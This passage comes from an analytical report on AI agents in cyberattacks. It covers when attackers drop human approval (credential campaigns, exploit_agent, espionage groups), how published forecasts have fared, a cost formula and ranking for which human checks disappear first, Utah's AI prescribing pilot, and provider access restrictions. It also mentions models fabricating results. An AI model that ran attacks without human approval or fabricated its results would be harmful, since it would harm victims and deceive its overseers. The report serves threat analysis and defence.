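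The second attack reached many more organisations because of what the provider held and how many customers it had. A person who picks such a provider as a target can do more harm with one carefully supervised break-in than an unattended agent does with hundreds of attacks on small websites. GTG-10007's collectors were highly autonomous, but much of their work was reading public web pages.

### Where approval disappears first

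One explanation for most of these cases is that operators drop approval when software can check whether the agent succeeded, mistakes do little harm to the operation, and one target is as good as another. A human reviewer then adds little, because the software can detect failures and an agent that ruins its chances with one website can move on to the next.

The six-hour campaign meets all three conditions. A stolen credential either works or doesn't, the criminal lost almost nothing when an attempt failed, and he or she could use credentials from many different organisations. Symantec's agent would also meet them if it worked as designed. Exploit_agent meets them fairly well, though its operator was interested in French websites, so some targets were more useful than others.

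Errors cost attackers even less when they use stolen computing. Matthews reports that some companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day after criminals ran AI systems on their cloud accounts. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest network cost $168, so $100,000 would pay for almost 600 runs at that price.

GTG-10007's collectors only partly meet these conditions. Software can confirm that an agent downloaded a page but not that the page matters to a spy agency, and a relevance score from another model isn't conclusive. The group also chose its websites for their subject, so it couldn't freely swap one for another. The only condition clearly met is that mistakes do the operation little harm, which suggests that this alone may be enough for agents to run without human approval.

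Some misusers keep people in the work even when all three conditions roughly hold. In the romance scams that Gressel and colleagues studied, a lost victim was easy to replace and a poor message did little harm to the operation. The scam compounds could also count how many victims replied or paid. Workers used ChatGPT to draft and translate messages, but people still ran the conversations. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to automating the whole scam, because trafficked labour was cheaper. Any explanation of why misusers keep people in the work therefore has to include the cost of labour as well as the consequences of an agent's mistakes.

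The espionage group GTG-20006 let scheduled jobs copy files without human approval, even from victims it could not easily replace, perhaps because a person had already chosen those victims and the copying was routine. Google also found a China-linked group building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Google didn't report seeing that framework complete an attack, and its builders may still add approvals before the riskiest steps. If they don't, that would weaken the idea that spies will keep approving break-ins because they have so much to lose from exposure.

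GTG-50020 is also an awkward case. Its attacks on AI companies shared the goal of reaching one unreleased model, which had no substitute. But the companies were alternative routes to that model, so the operator could abandon one and try another. The deciding factor may be whether the operator has a substitute for a particular attempt, even if the final goal has none.

The evidence probably makes the explanation look stronger than it is. Operators who don't fear detection tend to run noisy attacks and leave servers exposed, which makes them easier to find. A spy agency that ran quiet attacks without human approval might not appear in any of these reports, so the cases above don't show that unattended operations are always crude.

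People who remove human approval from an operation don't always do so because of cost or reliability. GTG-27005, a weapons design in Anthropic's report, left the most serious decision to software. That is evidence of what its designer intended, but not of how well the software would decide.

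## Forecasts of which human decisions will disappear first

On 7 May 2025, eighteen months before Google described exploit_agent, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely up to 2027. Its report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, adds that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop".

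Most of the other forecasts that give a date come from companies that sell AI or security products. *Preparing for Threats to Come* (Greenberg, 2025) announced Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* on 4 November 2025 and described it as an extension of trends the company could already see. Steve Ledzian, Google Cloud's chief technology officer for security in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region, gave two forecasts for 2027 in an article by the Thai news site Posttoday (2026).

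| Source and date | Expectation | What would count as right | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024 | More advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025 | No documented advanced use before 2025 | Probably right |
| NCSC, May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to 2027 | No such attack by the deadline | Still open |
| Google Cloud, November 2025 | In 2026, attackers would increasingly use agents to automate steps across an attack | More attackers using agents at several stages | Right, but hard to get wrong |
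| Anthropic, November 2025 | Barriers to sophisticated attacks would keep falling | Smaller or less skilled groups running such attacks | Right |
| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | Using AI inside victims' networks would become the baseline if the trend continued | Most malicious accounts using it there | Nobody has repeated the count |
| Google, quoted by Otto, November 2026 | Attackers were "highly likely" to keep using automated frameworks | More campaigns that use them | Too early |
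| Ledzian, in Posttoday, November 2026 | In 2027, attack systems would need only a named target and would be harder to detect | A documented attack in which a person only named the target | Too early |

### Whether the NCSC's forecast has failed

Exploit_agent clearly meets only one of the NCSC's three conditions, in that it was fully automated from finding a weakness to attempting a break-in. It may not have been end-to-end, because a person may have run the scripts for exploring victims' networks. The NCSC doesn't define "advanced", but automatic attacks on websites that had missed an update probably don't qualify. Craig Costello, the computer scientist who commented on Google's findings, told Information Age that government-backed groups kept an "edge" in sophisticated, long-running operations against chosen targets.

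The NCSC wrote about the "development" of such attacks, so on a loose reading a laboratory demonstration could prove its forecast wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened practice network without human help, which looks more advanced than anything Google attributed to exploit_agent, but nobody was defending that network. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened environment with active defenders. Until an agent beats defenders like those, the laboratory evidence doesn't settle whether the forecast was wrong either.

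The deadline is also unclear. The forecast period ends in less than four weeks if "to 2027" means until the year begins, or in almost 13 months if it includes the whole year.

Even a clear counterexample would be only moderate evidence against the NCSC's judgement, because "unlikely" things sometimes happen. Suppose "unlikely" means a 30% chance. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. The NCSC would score 0.09 if no such attack occurred and 0.49 if one did. A forecaster who said 50% would score 0.25 either way.

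The NCSC gave no probability for its statement that skilled people must stay in the loop. It seems to have meant advanced attacks, and for those the statement still holds as far as anyone has documented. It would already be wrong for simple theft, since agents ran the six-hour credential campaign without manual intervention.

The NCSC's less prominent forecasts have mostly matched later events. It predicted that skilled attackers would almost certainly experiment with rapid changes to malicious software to avoid detection, and GTG-20006's agents later did this. It also predicted that AI would very probably help skilled attackers find and exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of eight a month in 2025. The increase fits the forecast, but the count doesn't show how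 many of the flaws AI helped to find.

In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC was less accurate about who would benefit. It expected sophisticated uses of AI to be limited to attackers with good training data, expertise in both AI and hacking, and ample resources. In 2025, the extortionist behind GTG-2002 and the state-backed group GTG-1002 both used an ordinary commercial coding agent, and neither needed to train a model.

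The judgement about long attacks in the International AI Safety Report 2026 can't be scored the same way, because it described the AI systems of the time and wasn't a prediction.

### Forecasts that are hard to get wrong

Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) supports Google Cloud's forecast for 2026. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, wrote in September that attackers had moved that year from asking chatbots for help to having agents orchestrate attacks. But Google was in effect assessing its own forecast, and even a small increase in the use of agents would have made it right. If anything, the forecast was too cautious. It anticipated automated "steps", and a year later Google reported exploit_agent, which needed no approvals between steps.

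Google Cloud also expected groups like ShinyHunters to use cloned voices in phone fraud, often to impersonate executives or IT staff. Voice-clone scams have grown, but that doesn't confirm the forecast for ShinyHunters, because most of the confirmed break-ins by one suspected affiliate began with exposed credentials.

Anthropic wrote in November 2025, about the models available then, that fabricated results remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models still make false claims, but unattended attacks have happened because software can test whether a login works. Fabricated results remain an obstacle where no program can test the agent's claim.

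Anthropic predicted that barriers would keep falling and that less experienced groups could run attacks of this kind. One activist hacker then got into at least 14 organisations. Otto adds that Google saw attackers use freely available attack frameworks against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia, so some groups no longer need to build a scaffold like GTG-1002's.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published their expectation that using AI to move through a victim's network would become "baseline". In their sample, 6.5% of accounts had used Claude this way, so the share would have to rise almost eightfold if "baseline" means more than half of accounts. Repeating the study would test this, but it would not show how many people had stopped approving the agent's steps. All of their observations fitted existing entries in the ATT&CK catalogue, which had no entry for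 an AI acting without human intervention. Investigators who rely on the catalogue could therefore record every technique in an attack without recording whether a person or the AI chose it.

Ledzian's forecast is the most useful of the recent ones because it specifies which decision a person will still make. He expects the operator to name a target and the system to do the rest. He also expects attacks to become stealthier and more precise. If they do, investigators will find fewer of these systems, and his forecast about autonomy will be harder to confirm.

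### An order based on four questions

None of these forecasts ranks the human decisions. The cases of misuse suggest ranking them by whether software can test if the decision was right, how serious an error would be, whether the operator can undo the error, and whether the decision sets the operator's aims.

The first three fit into the rule for when review pays. Suppose software checks the agent's work first and catches a share m of its errors. A human review after that pays when

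p × (1 − m) × q × L > c,

where p is the agent's error rate, q is the share of remaining errors the person catches, L is the loss from an error and c is the cost of the review. If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, an error costs $1,000 and the person catches 80% of errors, review without a software check saves $160 per decision. At a cost of $20, it is clearly worthwhile. If software catches 95% of the errors first, human review saves only $8 and the operator should drop it, even though the agent is as unreliable as before. Being able to undo an error helps in a different way, by reducing L to the cost of undoing it.

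The fourth question doesn't fit the formula. A person choosing which ministry to spy on isn't checking the agent's work for errors, so that decision remains even if p is zero.

The order below is an inference from the cases, and no forecaster has published it:

| Expected order | Human decision | Can software test it? | Cost of an error | Can the operator undo it? | Does it set aims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
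| 1 | Confirming that logins and exploits work | Yes | Low | Usually | No |
| 2 | Approving attacks on interchangeable targets | Yes | Low | No, but another target will do | No |
| 3 | Repairing a stalled run | Often | Low to moderate | Often | No |
| 4 | Approving routine messages and propaganda | Partly, from replies or payments | Usually low | Sometimes | Rarely |
| 5 | Judging which stolen documents matter | Rarely | High for spies | Yes, if they keep the files | Partly |
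| 6 | Setting a ransom or closing a large fraud | Slowly, from payments | High | Rarely | Partly |
| 7 | Approving risky steps in a valuable network | Poorly, since defenders may hide what they know | Very high | No | Partly |
| 8 | Choosing the mission and the kinds of target | No | Very high | Only before the attack | Yes |

Some operators have already dropped the first two decisions in the table. The order in the middle is less certain and probably differs between misusers. A thief who sells stolen files in bulk may let software sort them long before a spy agency does. Appearing on a video call or testifying under one's own name doesn't belong in the order, because the person supplies a face or an identity and may not decide anything.

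The order also depends on human labour costing the operator something. Routine messages rank fourth, but scam compounds kept people typing them because trafficked workers cost less than a model. When c in the formula is very small, an operator can have reason to keep a person in place however well the software works.

The study of banned accounts contains some evidence against putting target choice last. Guru and colleagues list "the autonomous selection of targets" among the behaviours that distinguish the highest-risk attackers, but they don't say which cases they had in mind. They may have meant agents that extend a target list after people have chosen the kinds of organisation, as GTG-10007's did. That would fit the order, unlike an agent that chose the kinds of organisation itself. Ledzian's forecast also fits the order, but it is weak support because he had seen many of the same incidents.

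For the same reason, the cases already described can't test the predicted order, but new ones could refute it. The clearest refutation would be a spy agency that let agents choose which industries or ministries to target while its staff still approved each break-in. The order would also be wrong if well-resourced groups stopped approving risky steps inside valuable networks before they stopped reviewing stolen documents, or if groups with reliable automatic tests kept checking logins by hand. A single exception would be weak evidence, since the operator might be careless or short of staff.

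### How Utah plans to retire a doctor's check

Lawful organisations can remove a checkpoint on a published schedule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, by Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026), describes a state-approved trial in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check only a weekly sample.

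If physicians find no errors in the first 100 patients' prescriptions, we can be 95% confident that the AI's error rate is below about 3%. If they find none in the first 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians catch every mistake and that the AI's performance doesn't change. If they caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the rate for Anthropic's paid testers, finding no errors in the first 100 would rule out only error rates above about 22%.

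The weekly sample is meant to catch later changes. Suppose physicians check ten prescriptions a week (an invented number) and the error rate rises to 5%. They would have a 40% chance of seeing an error in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks.

Few misusers could follow a schedule like this. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations, so even a perfect record would have ruled out only error rates above about 10%. A group that loses its accounts and switches to another model must restart its count. But someone testing stolen logins can collect 500 results in an afternoon, which is another reason to expect that checkpoint to disappear first.

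Utah also limits the harm from an error before it relaxes the review. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, and a doctor who finds a poor choice a week later can usually change it. An operator spying on a valuable network would have trouble using the middle stage of Utah's schedule, in which the review comes after the decision, for risky steps. By the time of the review, the agent may have already alerted the victim, and the operator can't undo that.

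### What sets the pace

Misusers don't all get access to new abilities at once. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download and run trail the best closed models by six to seven months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as it recently has for METR's tasks, the downloadable models would handle tasks between a quarter and a third as long as the best closed models can.

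The lag between closed and downloadable models suggests a rough upper limit on how long misusers who avoid monitored services will have to keep a human check. Once a closed model is good enough to make the check unnecessary, a downloadable one should follow within a little over half a year, though misusers may take longer to notice or trust it. Some won't wait, because they can use closed models until a provider catches them. Otto reports that exploit_agent combined leading models with ones that ran locally.

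Providers can lengthen the delay by restricting their best models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 and gave access to organisations that maintain critical software. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, it added 150 organisations in 15 countries in June. Governments can intervene more abruptly. When Csernatoni and Pawlak were writing, a US directive had required Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, which effectively disabled the models for every customer. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

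Guru and colleagues describe a narrower restriction, in which Anthropic's most capable models automatically block prohibited requests such as mass data theft, while verified defenders can still do work that attackers might also request. Such restrictions may keep people in malicious pipelines for longer, but their presence would reveal little about what the model could do, because they would be there to work around the block. Once a downloadable model catches up, anyone can use it despite the provider's block.

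Defenders have more lasting influence because they can make an error more damaging to the attacker. In the earlier worked example, an unattended agent did far better than an operator who approved each step if detection meant losing only one target, but far worse if the first detection ended the campaign.

The two do equally well, with about three expected successes each, when about one detection in 15 ends the whole campaign. With that example's invented figures, operators would have a reason to bring human approval back if more than about one in 15 of the victims that detected the agent warned the others in time for them to block it.

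Chester Chua, who leads AI and cyber security policy for Google Cloud in the Asia-Pacific region, recommends that governments share information across borders about the security of AI agents, Posttoday reports. Chua also points to South Korea, which suspended long-standing network separation rules so that financial institutions could use AI for defence.

Defenders also have their own reasons to remove human checkpoints, because a warning can't stop an agent that has already finished. Google's Kelli Vanderlee told Information Age that agents now achieve objectives "in seconds and minutes". Google Cloud had expected AI to let security analysts approve the containment of an attack in minutes instead of hours, but even that may be too slow against the fastest agents.

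The NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks and a large number that don't. Attackers will probably start running unattended attacks first against organisations that fall behind, while still approving moves against the best-defended ones.
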